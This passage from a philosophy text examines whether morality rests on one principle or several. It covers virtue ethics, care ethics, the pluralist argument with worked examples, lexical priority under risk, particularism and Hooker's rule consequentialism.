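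In 2003 Robert Johnson described a man who habitually lies, even about things that don't matter. He decides to change, and on a therapist's advice he starts writing down every lie he tells, to help him notice when he is lying. This is surely what he ought to do. But a virtuous person has no habit of lying, and so would never keep a record of his lies. If an act is right only when a virtuous person would do it, the man doesn't act rightly in keeping one. The same problem arises for someone who avoids the ice-cream aisle because he can't resist ice cream, since a person with perfect self-control could walk past the freezer.

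We can't solve this by including the man's bad habit in his circumstances, because then we would have to imagine a virtuous person who habitually lies. A more promising idea is to ask what a virtuous person would advise him to do. She would probably recommend the notebook because it would help him stop deceiving people, but this was already a good reason to keep one before she advised it.

Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, suggests that right acts are those supported by a virtuous person's reasons, even if a virtuous person would never do them. An honest woman cares about not deceiving people, and the same concern gives the liar a reason to keep his notebook. This explains Johnson's case well, but it changes what makes acts right. Not deceiving people may be a good reason for the liar to reform because a virtuous person has that reason, or she may be virtuous partly because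 she recognises that it is a good reason. In the second case, the reason is more basic than the virtue.

*Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics* considers several other repairs. One is to call an act wrong if and only if a vicious person would do it. But vicious people also do things that aren't wrong. Parfit's gangster pays for his coffee, and a cunning liar might also write down his lies to keep his stories straight. Another repair is to say that keeping the notebook is wrong but still a good thing to do, which would be strange to tell a man who has decided to become honest.

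### Empathic concern

Care ethics began in the 1980s with the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, who thought moral theorists had paid too much attention to rules between strangers and too little to how people look after one another. Most care ethicists don't propose a master principle, but Michael Slote did in *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007). He held that an act is wrong if and only if it shows a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. He used "empathy" to mean feeling what another person feels, as when a friend's pain hurts you too.

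Slote's principle explains why parents may favour their own children, since nobody with normal empathy feels as much for a stranger's child. He thought it also explained constraints. We recoil more strongly from causing a death than from failing to prevent one, so a surgeon who could calmly cut up her healthy patient would lack normal empathy.

People we never meet are a harder case. In *Caring* (1984), Noddings held that a caring relationship is complete only when the other person responds, as a baby does by smiling at its mother. She concluded that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she couldn't complete that relationship without neglecting the people she already cared for. This avoids the extreme demands of utilitarianism, but only by denying that we have an obligation to care for the starving, even when a small donation would save a life. Noddings later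 gave more importance to caring about distant people, as distinct from caring for them directly, and treated it as a source of our concern for justice.

Slote could include distant strangers because fully developed empathy extends to them, though less strongly. He thought that ignoring a child drowning in front of us is worse than ignoring one starving abroad because we feel more for the drowning child. On his view, we should therefore give something to famine relief, but much less than Singer wanted.

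The main objection to Slote's principle is that empathy for one person can lead people to treat others unjustly. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues told people about Sheri, a seriously ill ten-year-old on a waiting list for treatment, and let them move her ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt.

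Slote could reply that these people's empathy wasn't fully developed, because they had thought only about Sheri. But he explained the drowning child case by saying that even fully developed empathy is stronger towards someone in front of us. If so, an official who has met Sheri will still feel more for her than for the children he knows only as names on a list. If we say that his empathy isn't fully developed until he feels equally for all the children, we are using fairness to decide how much empathy he should have.

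Slote also argued that laws and institutions are just when they express their makers' empathic concern for everyone affected. A legislator who cared about every sick child might well set up a strict waiting list. But the official who applies it should then treat a child he has never met before Sheri, whose mother is crying in his office.

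## The general argument: why every single principle meets the same objection

The official who moves Sheri up the waiting list makes much the same mistake as the utilitarian surgeon. He responds to how strongly he feels for one child and ignores fairness to the others, while she responds to the number of lives and ignores her patient's refusal. Many pluralists think that anyone who tries to base all of morality on one consideration will face similar counterexamples. Their argument has four premises.

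1. At least two considerations matter in themselves to whether an act is right.
2. They can vary independently, so they sometimes favour different acts.
3. Neither always beats the other. In some conflicts one should win, and in some the other.
4. A principle that tracks only one of them takes its side in every conflict.

It follows that a principle that tracks only one of them gives the wrong verdict somewhere.

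### A worked example

Suppose that only two things matter, how much good an act does and whether it keeps a promise, and that keeping a promise is worth 50 units of good. Let G(a) be the good that act a would do, and let K(a) be 1 if it keeps the promise and 0 if it doesn't. The right act is the one with the highest score:

R(a) = G(a) + 50 × K(a)

Now compare an act utilitarian, who looks only at G, with an absolute promise-keeper, who looks only at K.

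| Good done by keeping | Good done by breaking | Score for keeping | Score for breaking | Right act | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 1,050 | 990 | Keep | Nobody |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,050 | 1,001 | Keep | The utilitarian |
| 1,000 | 1,051 | 1,050 | 1,051 | Break | The promise-keeper |

The figure of 50 is invented, but changing it only changes how much good would justify breaking the promise. If a promise were worth 5,000 units, the utilitarian would be wrong more often and the promise-keeper less often, but each would still be wrong sometimes. Both are right whenever the two considerations agree, which may be most of the time, so either principle can seem correct to someone who hasn't looked for conflicts.

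The example uses addition, but Kagan warned against assuming that moral considerations add up. Suppose instead that the good done by keeping a promise counts 1.05 times as much. The verdicts in the table stay the same. If keeping the promise would produce 100,000 units of good, breaking it would have to produce more than 105,000 to be justified, instead of more than 100,050, but the utilitarian and the promise-keeper would still each make mistakes.

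The argument needs no formula. If you should keep the promise when breaking it would do 1,001 units of good, but break it when that would do 1,051, then the utilitarian and the promise-keeper are each wrong once, whatever explains the correct verdicts. The utilitarian breaks the promise in both cases, and the promise-keeper keeps it in both.

### The principles compared

Most of the principles that philosophers have proposed in place of utilitarianism run into the same trouble.

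| Principle | What it tracks | What it neglects | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Total well-being | Consent, desert, promises | The surgeon's healthy patient |
| Kant's universal law | Whether everyone could act on the maxim | What the act does to its victim | The man who cheats only dentists on leap days |
| Kant's formula of humanity | Whether people can consent to how we treat them | How much is at stake | Black's toe and the child's life |
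| Self-ownership | Who owns what | Need | The drowning child |
| Scanlon's 1998 contractualism | The strongest single objection | How many people object | Blue and the million others |
| Maximin | The worst-off person | Everyone else | One person gains 1 unit while 999 lose 38 each |
| Slote's care ethics | Empathic concern | Fairness to people we haven't met | Sheri on the waiting list |

Virtue ethics isn't in the table because Hursthouse's formula tracks more than one consideration. A virtuous person cares about honesty, kindness, justice and much else, so we can't say in advance what the formula leaves out. Its difficulty with the reforming liar was different. The argument therefore applies only to principles that leave out something that matters, and a monist can avoid it by finding one that doesn't.

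### Does the argument assume pluralism?

Monists will object to the words "matter in themselves". If that phrase means that neither consideration gets its importance from anything more basic, the argument starts by assuming that morality has at least two basic principles, and so it is useless against anyone who doubts this.

Pluralists can avoid the circle by claiming only that each consideration makes a difference to what is right when we hold the other fixed. Ross's contrast between choosing with and without a promise supports this claim about promises without explaining why promises matter. The argument then shows that any correct principle must take into account both promises and the good we do, but it leaves open whether a deeper principle could cover both. Scanlon's contractualist account of promises is meant to supply one.

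In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, foundational pluralism holds that there are several values at the most basic level, while non-foundational pluralism holds that there are several values at the level of choice but a single deeper value explains them all. The cautious version of the argument supports only non-foundational pluralism, which even Moore accepted.

To go further, pluralists need a reason to think that there is no deeper principle. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised the surgeon case, offered one when she denied that anything is simply good. A book may be good to read, good for teaching logic or good for children. Moore had given "Books are good" as a possible, though false, answer to the question "What is good?", but Thomson couldn't see what it would mean. If she is right, there is no single property for us to maximise, as Moore's principle requires. That would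 be a serious problem for Moore, but not for Kant or Scanlon, who don't tell us to maximise goodness.

### Regret and amends

Bernard Williams and the American philosopher Michael Stocker looked for evidence of pluralism in how we feel after making the right choice. If you take £10 instead of £5, it would be silly to regret the £5. But if you rightly spend an evening with your dying aunt instead of going to your daughter's concert, you may reasonably regret missing it, even though you would choose the same again. According to a statement of Stocker's argument in BEARS, an online philosophy review, if the two goods were of the same kind, the lesser would contain nothing that the greater lacked, and there would be nothing to regret.

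The philosopher Thomas Hurka answered that this confuses a different kind of good with a different instance of the same kind. Suppose you have one theatre ticket, and you give it to Ben because he would get 10 units of pleasure from the play and Cara would get only 5. You can still wish that Cara had enjoyed it too, because her pleasure isn't part of Ben's in the way that £5 is part of £10. Hurka (1996) says the same about a pleasure you could have had at a different time, and about giving up a discussion of philosophy for the greater pleasure of eating bagels. On his view, we should care about good things in proportion to their value, so you should be more pleased for Ben than sorry for Cara, but still somewhat sorry.

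Stocker (1996) agreed that you could rationally regret Cara's loss but denied that a monist could explain it. Nobody regrets seeing a film at one cinema when they could have had the same pleasure at another. If it matters that the pleasure would have been Cara's, he thought, then Cara and Ben matter separately, and the theory is already pluralist. Hurka replied that this makes Stocker's claim empty, because any theory that allowed regret would then count as pluralist. He counts a theory as monist if it gives the same explanation of why every good thing is good, and "because it is pleasure" explains why Ben's pleasure and Cara's are both good.

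The philosopher Alison McIntyre raised a different objection. Hurka had said that you can regret missing an outcome that would have been better for Cara, though worse overall. McIntyre thought this regret was mistaken because it ignores what Ben would have lost. Hurka wasn't sure she was wrong, but pointed out that pluralists face the same objection. If they regret losing some knowledge for a greater pleasure, they are ignoring the pleasure.

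Hooker (1996) thought Hurka had settled the matter, and he seems right. A lifeguard who saves five swimmers and loses a sixth will grieve for the sixth, without having to think that his life had a different kind of value from the others'. Even if Stocker's argument worked, it would show only that there are several kinds of good, which Moore accepted without giving up his single principle.

Stocker pointed out that a theory with only one good can still have more than one principle, so we can't tell whether it is monist by counting its goods. A theorist could say that pleasure is the only good, but that pleasure given to someone we have made a promise to counts double when we work out what is right. Promises would then matter in their own right, although they aren't among the theory's goods.

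What we owe people after justifiably letting them down is better evidence than regret that promises matter even when they don't change what we should do. When you stop at the road accident, the friend you promised to meet waits an hour for nothing, and the café owner loses the sale of two coffees. Suppose these losses are equally bad. You still owe your friend an explanation, and perhaps lunch, but you owe the café owner nothing. Philosophers call what you still owe a moral remainder. It isn't a penalty for acting wrongly, because you did the right thing. The natural explanation is Ross's, that the promise still counts after the victims' need has outweighed it.

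Utilitarians can explain this by saying that apologies repair friendships and keep promises credible. We can test that explanation as Ross tested the explanation of promises. Suppose your friend is about to emigrate, nobody else will ever hear about the missed appointment, and apologising would give him 10 units of comfort and cause you 11 units of embarrassment. Most people would still think you owed him an apology. A utilitarian can dismiss this judgement as the product of a habit that is usually useful but has no use here, as with the two dying men. A contractualist can accept that you owe the apology, since people could reject a principle that let us break promises without apologising. So remainders add to the evidence that promises make a difference, but not to the evidence that nothing deeper explains why.

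### Can the considerations always come apart?

Promises and well-being can vary independently because, as Ross's algebra showed, we can raise the benefit to B and leave everything else alone.

Other pairs may be inseparable. For example, if Kant was right that his formulas of universal law and humanity are equivalent, no act can satisfy one and violate the other. A monist can also link two considerations by definition, such as by counting a broken promise as a bad result in itself, but the principle then depends on promises as well as well-being.

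### When one consideration always wins

A monist might grant that several things matter and can conflict, but say they have a fixed order of priority. Mill, for example, seems to have thought that no amount of bodily pleasure could outweigh the pleasures of the intellect, and Parfit suggested that no amount of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

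Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, points out that if all our duties were strictly ranked, we could combine them into one long principle. It would forbid the worst kind of act absolutely, forbid the second worst except when committing it was the only way to avoid the worst, and continue like this down the list. The combined principle would settle every conflict, which is much of what monists want, though its parts needn't have a common source.

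Lexical priority does not work for promises, because nobody thinks you should walk past an accident to be on time for coffee. It is more plausible for the gravest wrongs, such as killing or punishing the innocent, but even there it is a problem when we aren't sure whether an act would be one of those wrongs.

Suppose killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the benefits. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three views about an act that only risks killing one.

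- It is wrong if there is any risk at all. But driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. If keeping promises had the same priority, nearly everything would be wrong, since you may always have forgotten a promise that forbids what you are about to do.
- The prohibition applies only when we are certain. But we are almost never certain, so it would almost never apply.
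- The act is wrong if the risk is above some threshold, such as 10%. Below the threshold, enough good can justify it.

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) found a problem with the threshold, even though it looks like the sensible choice. Suppose two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Under your theory, you should shoot a skier who is trying to murder the people below, but must never shoot one who doesn't know he is about to cause an avalanche. You can't tell whether either skier intends to kill anyone.

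Let the threshold t be 10%, and let each skier have an independent 8% chance, p, of being innocent. The risk of killing an innocent person is then:

- If you shoot one skier: p = 0.08, which is below t
- If you shoot both: 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² = 0.16 − 0.0064 = 0.1536, which is above t

So you may shoot either skier regardless of whether you shoot the other, but you may not shoot both. This theory breaks a rule that Huemer thinks any sensible theory must obey, which he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong.

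He finds the same trouble with goods that always outweigh others. Suppose artistic masterpieces always matter more than relieving poverty, provided the chance of getting one is high enough. You have $20,000 to give away, and each of two struggling artists needs $10,000. Neither gift alone would make a masterpiece likely enough, so each $10,000 should go to the poor. But the two gifts together would, so all the money should go to the artists.

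One reply is to judge each shot separately and ignore the combined risk. But suppose you could kill both skiers with one bullet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, it isn't plausible that you may kill both with two bullets but not with one. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, answers that a single shot can carry out two choices. For example, someone who presses one button that both tells a friend a white lie and steals $1,000 for charity makes two choices. But this doesn't help if you have only one bullet and can't shoot the skiers separately. You then have just one choice, with a 15% risk, and the theory forbids it. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

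Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch suggest applying the threshold to each person instead of to each act. Neither skier faces more than an 8% risk of being wrongly killed, so you may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the problem returns when one person faces several separate risks. A threshold for each person also favours spreading risks. With a limit of 10%, you could expose a hundred people to a 9% risk each, and expect to kill nine of them, but you could not expose one person to an 11% risk.

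Any particular threshold also looks arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive one from an example. You have a ticket to a game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If keeping promises has absolute priority, keeping one is better than any enjoyment, and breaking one is worse than any boredom. If the chance that you promised is at least a half, then painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. So you should paint.

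This is a neat way to get a threshold without simply picking one. But the threshold is one half both for helping with a paintbrush and for sending a man to prison, and nobody thinks a judge may convict a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts that the argument sets only a minimum standard and that it remains a problem that some wrongs are more serious than others.

He also argues against all absolute prohibitions. Suppose a person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others for certain. Then a thousand people may each do so, in different places and with different people at risk. It then seems that one person may take a thousand such risks over a lifetime, or all at once, or by pressing a single button. She is then almost certain to kill somebody, and on average she will kill ten. It hardly seems worse if the risks are linked so that she will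 kill exactly ten, or if she knows their names. But then she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save ten thousand. Anyone who wants to keep the absolute prohibition has to reject one of these steps, none of which is easy to reject.

Another way to keep the priority is to limit how much the lesser consideration can count for. Suppose saving lives never counts for more than 100 units, however many we save, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Then we may never knowingly kill an innocent person, but we may take a risk of just under 10% of killing one if enough lives depend on it, because a 10% chance of −1,000 counts as −100. The disadvantage is that once we are near the limit, saving millions more people adds almost nothing to the total.

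If we accept that disadvantage, one consideration always wins when we know what will happen, but the general argument still works when we don't. Someone who counted only the lives saved would wrongly allow an act that was certain to kill an innocent person if it saved a crowd, and someone who counted only the risk of killing the innocent would wrongly forbid a one-in-a-million risk that would save thousands. Nearly all real choices involve some risk, so each of these principles would still often be wrong.

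### Structure and track record

People often confuse this argument with a simpler one. *A Moral Pluralist Case for Libertarianism* argues that philosophers' repeated attempts to reduce morality to one sentence keep having absurd implications, so it may be time to give up. The article quotes the pluralist David Schmidtz, who compares monists to astronomers who insisted that planets move in circles. Their theories became simpler and more powerful once they accepted ellipses, which have two focal points. A periodic table with only one element would also be simpler, but it wouldn't make chemistry better.

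This argument relies on the past failures of single principles, not on premises about how considerations vary or conflict, so it counts against any principle that has failed, including those meant to account for every moral consideration. But past failures don't show that the next attempt will fail, and the serious attempts so far come from only a few traditions.

Schmidtz's comparisons also help pluralists less than they seem to. Newton later derived the elliptical orbits from his laws of motion and a single law of gravity, and physicists discovered that the atoms of every element consist of the same few kinds of particle. The earlier scientists were right to stop forcing the facts into a theory that didn't fit, but their successors found simpler explanations of those facts, and a monist could hope for a similar discovery in ethics.

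The general argument explains why single principles keep failing. It also predicts that if the next one fails, it will fail in a choice where something it leaves out should be decisive. But the argument doesn't show that the next principle will leave out anything important. We need actual cases for that, so the general argument and the argument from cases depend on each other. Each failure is some evidence that more than one thing matters.

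A principle can also avoid counterexamples by having very little content. According to the same article, Nozick, Rawls, the conservative John Finnis and the socialist G. A. Cohen all agree that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means, but disagree about what this requires. When they argue, they rely on more specific principles and on cases, and hardly at all on the general formula.

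### Does it prove too much?

Pluralists may be open to the same argument they use against monists. Ross's shortened list has five duties. If a sixth thing matters, such as the wishes of the dead about their funerals, someone who considers only those five will sometimes go wrong, just as the utilitarian does.

This shows that any list is wrong if it leaves out something that matters, but we still need a case to show that a particular list does. Still, if critics can reasonably expect the next master principle to leave something out, we can expect the same of the next list. The philosopher Richard Holton accepts that every moral truth has a principle behind it but thinks that no finite set of principles covers them all. On his view, "lying is wrong" means that an act is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it", where "that's it" means that no other principle supersedes this one in the case at hand.

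The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral thought doesn't depend on principles at all, a view known as particularism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, he distinguishes two kinds of principle. An absolute principle says that every act of some type is wrong overall, while a contributory principle says only that being of that type always counts against an act. Absolute principles can't conflict. If "never lie" and "always save a life when you can" were both absolute, a single case where only a lie could save a life would refute one of them. So unless there is only one absolute principle, or the principles can never apply to the same case, we have to turn to contributory principles like Ross's, which leave room for the conflicts we seem to face.

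But Dancy thinks that even these fail, because a consideration can count for an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third, a view he calls the holism of reasons. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to think it is blue. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it if you are protesting against a law that interferes with private life. Dancy thinks the same is true of moral reasons. For example, the pleasure that spectators get from a public hanging makes the hanging worse.

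The general argument requires only that promises matter in at least one case, so someone could accept it and still reject Ross's view that promises always count.

### How generalists reply

Generalists, who think that moral thought depends on principles, can accept that reasons vary between cases without giving up principles, because the variation may itself follow rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of Kant, who arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the act and the happiness are consistent with the categorical imperative. On this view, a principle determines when happiness counts.

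Hooker replies by making the principles more precise. If sadistic pleasure never counts in favour of an act, we can say that producing non-sadistic pleasure always does, and that producing sadistic pleasure always counts against. If a promise to steal has no force, we can restrict the promise-keeping principle to promises that aren't immoral. A particularist will look for another exception, such as a promise made at gunpoint, and the principle will need another clause. Hooker thinks some considerations need no such clauses. He asks how the fact that an act would promote justice could ever fail to count in its favour.

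The philosopher Selim Berker has a more basic objection. Particularists say that reasons "count in favour" of acts, but he thinks they must also deny that any finite rule describes how reasons combine to produce a verdict. He argues that this makes it unclear what "counting in favour" means. Ross can say that an act would be right if keeping a promise were its only relevant feature, but Dancy would have to add conditions about what else is or isn't true.

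Jackson and Smith, who used the skiers example against absolutism, also argued against particularism, with Philip Pettit. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024), first published in 2000, they start with how facts change our verdicts. You hear that someone broke a promise, and you think she acted wrongly. You then learn that she had to break it to save a life, and you change your mind. Then you learn that many more people died because she broke it, and you think again that she acted wrongly.

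Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, describes an argument for moral principles. We learned the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples, yet we can apply it to acts we have never come across before. This would be mysterious if wrong acts had nothing in common except being wrong, so we must have picked up a pattern. The pattern may be very complicated, and it may be a list of alternatives. Perhaps every wrong act has feature F1, F2 or F3, though no single feature belongs to them all. But if there is a pattern, we could in principle state it.

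The argument needs this step about learning. Nearly everyone accepts that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. This guarantees that some moral generalisations are true, but they may only list every detail of every possible wrong act, and neither side would call such a list a principle.

Tsu replies that nobody has produced the pattern even for an ordinary word like "game". If it is too complicated to state, Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how creatures with limited minds learned it. He also discusses an alternative, drawing on Dancy and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, that we learn concepts from prototypes. You might recognise a new game because it is enough like chess or football, without relying on anything that all games share.

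This is a fair challenge, but judging by prototypes is still partly principled, because we need to know which similarities matter. Someone who judges that taking a bicycle is wrong because it resembles a typical theft must be attending to whether the owner agreed, not to the bicycle's colour. If we can learn to do this reliably, we probably attend to a limited number of features.

A pattern need not be pluralist. A utilitarian could welcome the argument too, because "it failed to produce the most good" would also be a pattern. The argument gives pluralists some reason to expect their list to end, but only in the sense that the list of things we have learned to notice is finite, which doesn't make it complete. People who enjoyed watching dogs attack a chained bear had learned the word "wrong" in the normal way, and most of them could apply it to new cases of theft and fraud, but they didn't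 count what happened to the bear as wrong.

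## Single principles built to absorb the counterexamples

If wrong acts follow a pattern, a monist can try to state it as a single principle. Several philosophers have tried this while accepting most of the pluralist's verdicts. They agree that the surgeon may not cut up her healthy patient, and that you should keep your promise to A even if breaking it would do one more unit of good, but they think one principle implies both verdicts.

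### Counting wrongdoing as bad in itself

The simplest method is to say that a broken promise is bad in itself, as pain is. Suppose it counts as −50 units. In Ross's case, keeping the promise then produces 1,000 units and breaking it produces 1,001 − 50 = 951, so an ideal utilitarian should keep it. Ross answered the reply about trust by raising the benefit to B, but that doesn't help him here. An ideal utilitarian would break the promise if B would get 1,051 units, and Ross also thought that a large enough benefit justifies breaking one.

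The British philosopher A. C. Ewing wrote in 1948 that there seems to be "a special evil about lying" (quoted in Orsi 2012, *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts*). He thought this evil could help explain why lies are usually wrong, and that the explanation would not be circular because a lie is bad for being a lie, not for being wrong.

Ross denied that acts have value in themselves. He wrote that a man's paying a debt is in itself "no addition to the sum of values in the universe", though the man's motive may be good. Orsi tests this claim by comparing two worlds that contain the same amount of pain. In one, people cause the pain through violence, and in the other it has natural causes. We know nothing about the violent people's motives, and nobody benefits from what they do. The world without violence seems better, but Ross has to say the two are equally good.

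By 1939 Ross accepted that an observer can rightly be glad that a promise was kept. But he thought keeping a promise is good because it is a duty, while the ideal utilitarian thinks it is a duty because it is good. The philosopher Robert Shaver points out that the utilitarian can't explain why keeping promises is good, and Ross can't explain why it is a duty.

Oliver Johnson, whose cremation case caused trouble for Ross, tried to explain why some acts are good in themselves. He thought that telling the truth, for example, belongs to a way of life "fitting" to human beings. Orsi objects that Johnson explains nothing if "fitting" just means "good", argues in a circle if it means "right", and returns to something like hedonism if it means "likely to make people happy".

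A more serious problem arises when breaking one promise would prevent others from being broken. Suppose you have promised to pick A up from the station. On the way you meet Bea and Carl, who are stuck with a flat tyre and each about to break a similar promise to someone else. If you stop to help, they will keep their promises and you will break yours. The other benefits and harms are equal either way. At −50 each, two broken promises count as −100 and one counts as −50, so on this view you must break yours. Assigning a larger negative value to each broken promise doesn't help, because at −5,000 each the totals are −10,000 and −5,000.

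Orsi notes that Ross never considered this kind of case, so we don't know whether he would have objected. Many people might think it was fine to stop for Bea and Carl. But by the same arithmetic, Ada must kill Colin to prevent five killings, and far fewer people accept that. We could say instead that a kept promise is a good we should honour rather than maximise. That would avoid the verdict about Ada, but an ideal utilitarian can't say it, because it gives up the principle that we should always produce the most good.

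Stratton-Lake, in *Recalcitrant Pluralism*, argues that this method gives the wrong reason even when its verdict is correct. He uses a case from the philosopher H. A. Prichard, in which a landslide has destroyed a village's houses and food. Only one man is unhurt, and he can provide for only one person: himself, his father or a stranger. Each would benefit equally, yet Prichard thought everyone would agree that the man has a stronger duty to his father than to the stranger. Shaver replies that it is good in itself for a son to help his father, so helping him produces more good overall than helping the stranger.

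Suppose the son tosses a coin and helps the stranger. Stratton-Lake asks why his father has reason to resent this. On Shaver's account, the son's mistake was to make the world slightly less good than it could have been. Anyone could disapprove of that, but it doesn't explain why the son has wronged his father in particular. The pluralist's explanation is that the man he passed over is his father.

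Stratton-Lake also thinks that good people act for the same reasons that make their acts right, and that a good son wouldn't be thinking about the value of the world. This argument is less persuasive, because a utilitarian can say, as Railton did about Juan, that a good person's motives needn't match the criterion of rightness. The point about resentment is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on the son's motives.

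### Rankings that differ from person to person

Ada has to kill Colin only if everyone must rank the outcomes in the same way. We could instead let the ranking depend on who is acting. This is a form of consequentialising, which means restating a rival theory as an instruction to produce the best outcome, by changing what counts as best. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to take the features of an act that the theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences".

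Suppose we rank outcomes relative to Ada now, counting a killing she commits now as −1,000 and any other killing as −100. If she kills Colin, the total is −1,000. If she spares him and the gunman kills five people, it is −500, so she should spare him. This ranking also correctly implies that she should spare him if bombs she planted this morning would kill the five instead, because she isn't committing those killings now. Cases like this are why consequentialisers such as Douglas Portmore allow that the ranking may have to depend on the time as well as the person. If killing Colin would prevent eleven killings, sparing him would count as −1,100 and Ada should kill him, so this method can also handle constraints that aren't absolute.

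Some philosophers have suggested that every moral theory can be restated like this. Brown shows that this is false if everyone must share a single ranking. Let A be the set of outcomes someone can choose between, and R(A) the set of those it would be right to choose. Brown calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of all possible outcomes on which R(A) always consists of the highest-ranked outcomes in A. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions.

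- Agent neutrality: R(A) is the same whoever is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: R(A) is never empty.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is never right in any choice where x is available.

A theory that forbids me to kill one person to prevent you from killing two fails the first condition, since it gives us different aims. A theory fails the second if it absolutely forbids violating any right but allows that we sometimes can't avoid violating one. The third rules out theories on which we need only do enough good, such as one on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that the best available act would.

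| Well-being the available acts would produce | Minimum | Right acts |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

In the first row, 100 is right and 80 is wrong, so 100 must rank above 80. But in the second row both are right, so they must rank equally, and no single ranking can meet both requirements.

Letting the ranking differ from person to person avoids the first limit, but Brown thinks it also abandons the idea of a single good. Nobody has to choose between being me in one outcome and being you in another, so how we rank those two positions makes no difference to what anyone should do. If one such ranking fits a theory, many others fit it equally well. Brown concludes that these theories tell each of us to maximise something different. He considers the reply that two runners in a race share the aim of winning. But each wants to prevent what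 the other wants, so they share little more than a description of their aims. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues, against Brown and Portmore, that a consequentialism that gives everyone the same aim can still include constraints if we assess outcomes from a first-person point of view.

Even when consequentialising succeeds, we seem to learn little from it. To work out how bad it would be, relative to Ada, for her to kill Colin, we first have to decide whether she may kill him and how many lives would change the answer. Then we choose numbers that fit. Someone who thinks she must kill him to save five people can use the same method with different numbers, so no case about Ada can count for or against the method.

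Brown denies that the method is completely empty. If we define "the good" as the thing we ought to maximise, "we ought to maximise the good" sounds like a tautology, but it could still be false, because there may be no one thing that we ought to maximise. Similarly, chemists once defined phlogiston as the substance that burning releases, and "burning releases phlogiston" was false because burning releases no such substance. The principle is therefore a claim about the structure of our duties, but it doesn't specify what they are.

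Consequentialisers also want to keep the attractive idea that it can't be wrong to do what is best. But that idea is attractive because "best" seems to mean best overall. If Ada spares Colin, five people die instead of one, and calling this the best outcome relative to Ada doesn't make it better for the five.

In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker (2020) objects to both methods because each value they add, whether the badness of a lie or the special badness of my own killings, is another thing the theory assumes instead of explaining. We should prefer a theory that fits our considered judgements equally well with fewer assumptions, and Hooker thinks rule consequentialism is such a theory.

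### Hooker's rule consequentialism

Hooker, in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the best code of rules. The best code is the one that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalised it. Internalising a rule means learning what it says and becoming motivated to follow it. The expected value takes into account the burden of teaching the code. Hooker considers new generations in order to leave out the burden of getting adults to unlearn prejudices.

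He also allows us to give extra weight to the well-being of the worst off. Suppose group A has 10,000 people and group B has 100,000, and we count the well-being of A, the worse-off group, twice.

| | Each person in A | Each person in B | Plain total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First code | 1 | 10 | 1,010,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Second code | 8 | 9 | 980,000 | 1,060,000 |

The first code has the higher unweighted total, but the second ranks higher once we apply the weights. A theory like this can avoid the complaint about Ann and Ben.

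Hooker's rule consequentialism also handles secrecy much better than act utilitarianism. The surgeon may be certain that nobody will discover her operation, but we have to ask what would happen if nearly everyone accepted a rule that let doctors kill patients for their organs. Since a rule that nearly everyone has internalised can't be secret, the theory rules out both the sheriff's secret plan and Rawls's telishment.

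Critics have long said that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism. One version of the charge is that the best code would contain only one rule, to do the most good. But people who had internalised that rule would calculate before every decision, and they would do less good than if they followed ordinary rules, partly because others couldn't trust them. It would also be extremely difficult to teach children to care about strangers as much as about their families without weakening their love for their families.

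In the other version, we should keep improving the rules by adding exceptions. If breaking a promise would do one more unit of good, we should add a clause that allows it. After enough additions, the rules would permit exactly what act consequentialism permits. Hooker replies that each exception has drawbacks beyond the cases it covers. People rely less on promises when they know others are ready to make exceptions, and a code with thousands of clauses would take too much time and effort to teach. So the best code will be fairly short, and will sometimes forbid the act that would do the most good.

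The critics then say the theory is incoherent, because if the purpose of the rules is to do the most good, it seems irrational to follow them when this does less good. Hooker replies that a rule consequentialist needn't aim to do the most good. His example is Sue, whose basic moral aim is to act in ways she can defend impartially. She thinks following impartially justified rules is defensible, and that rule consequentialism gives the best account of which rules those are. This makes her position coherent, but it leaves open why she should accept that account.

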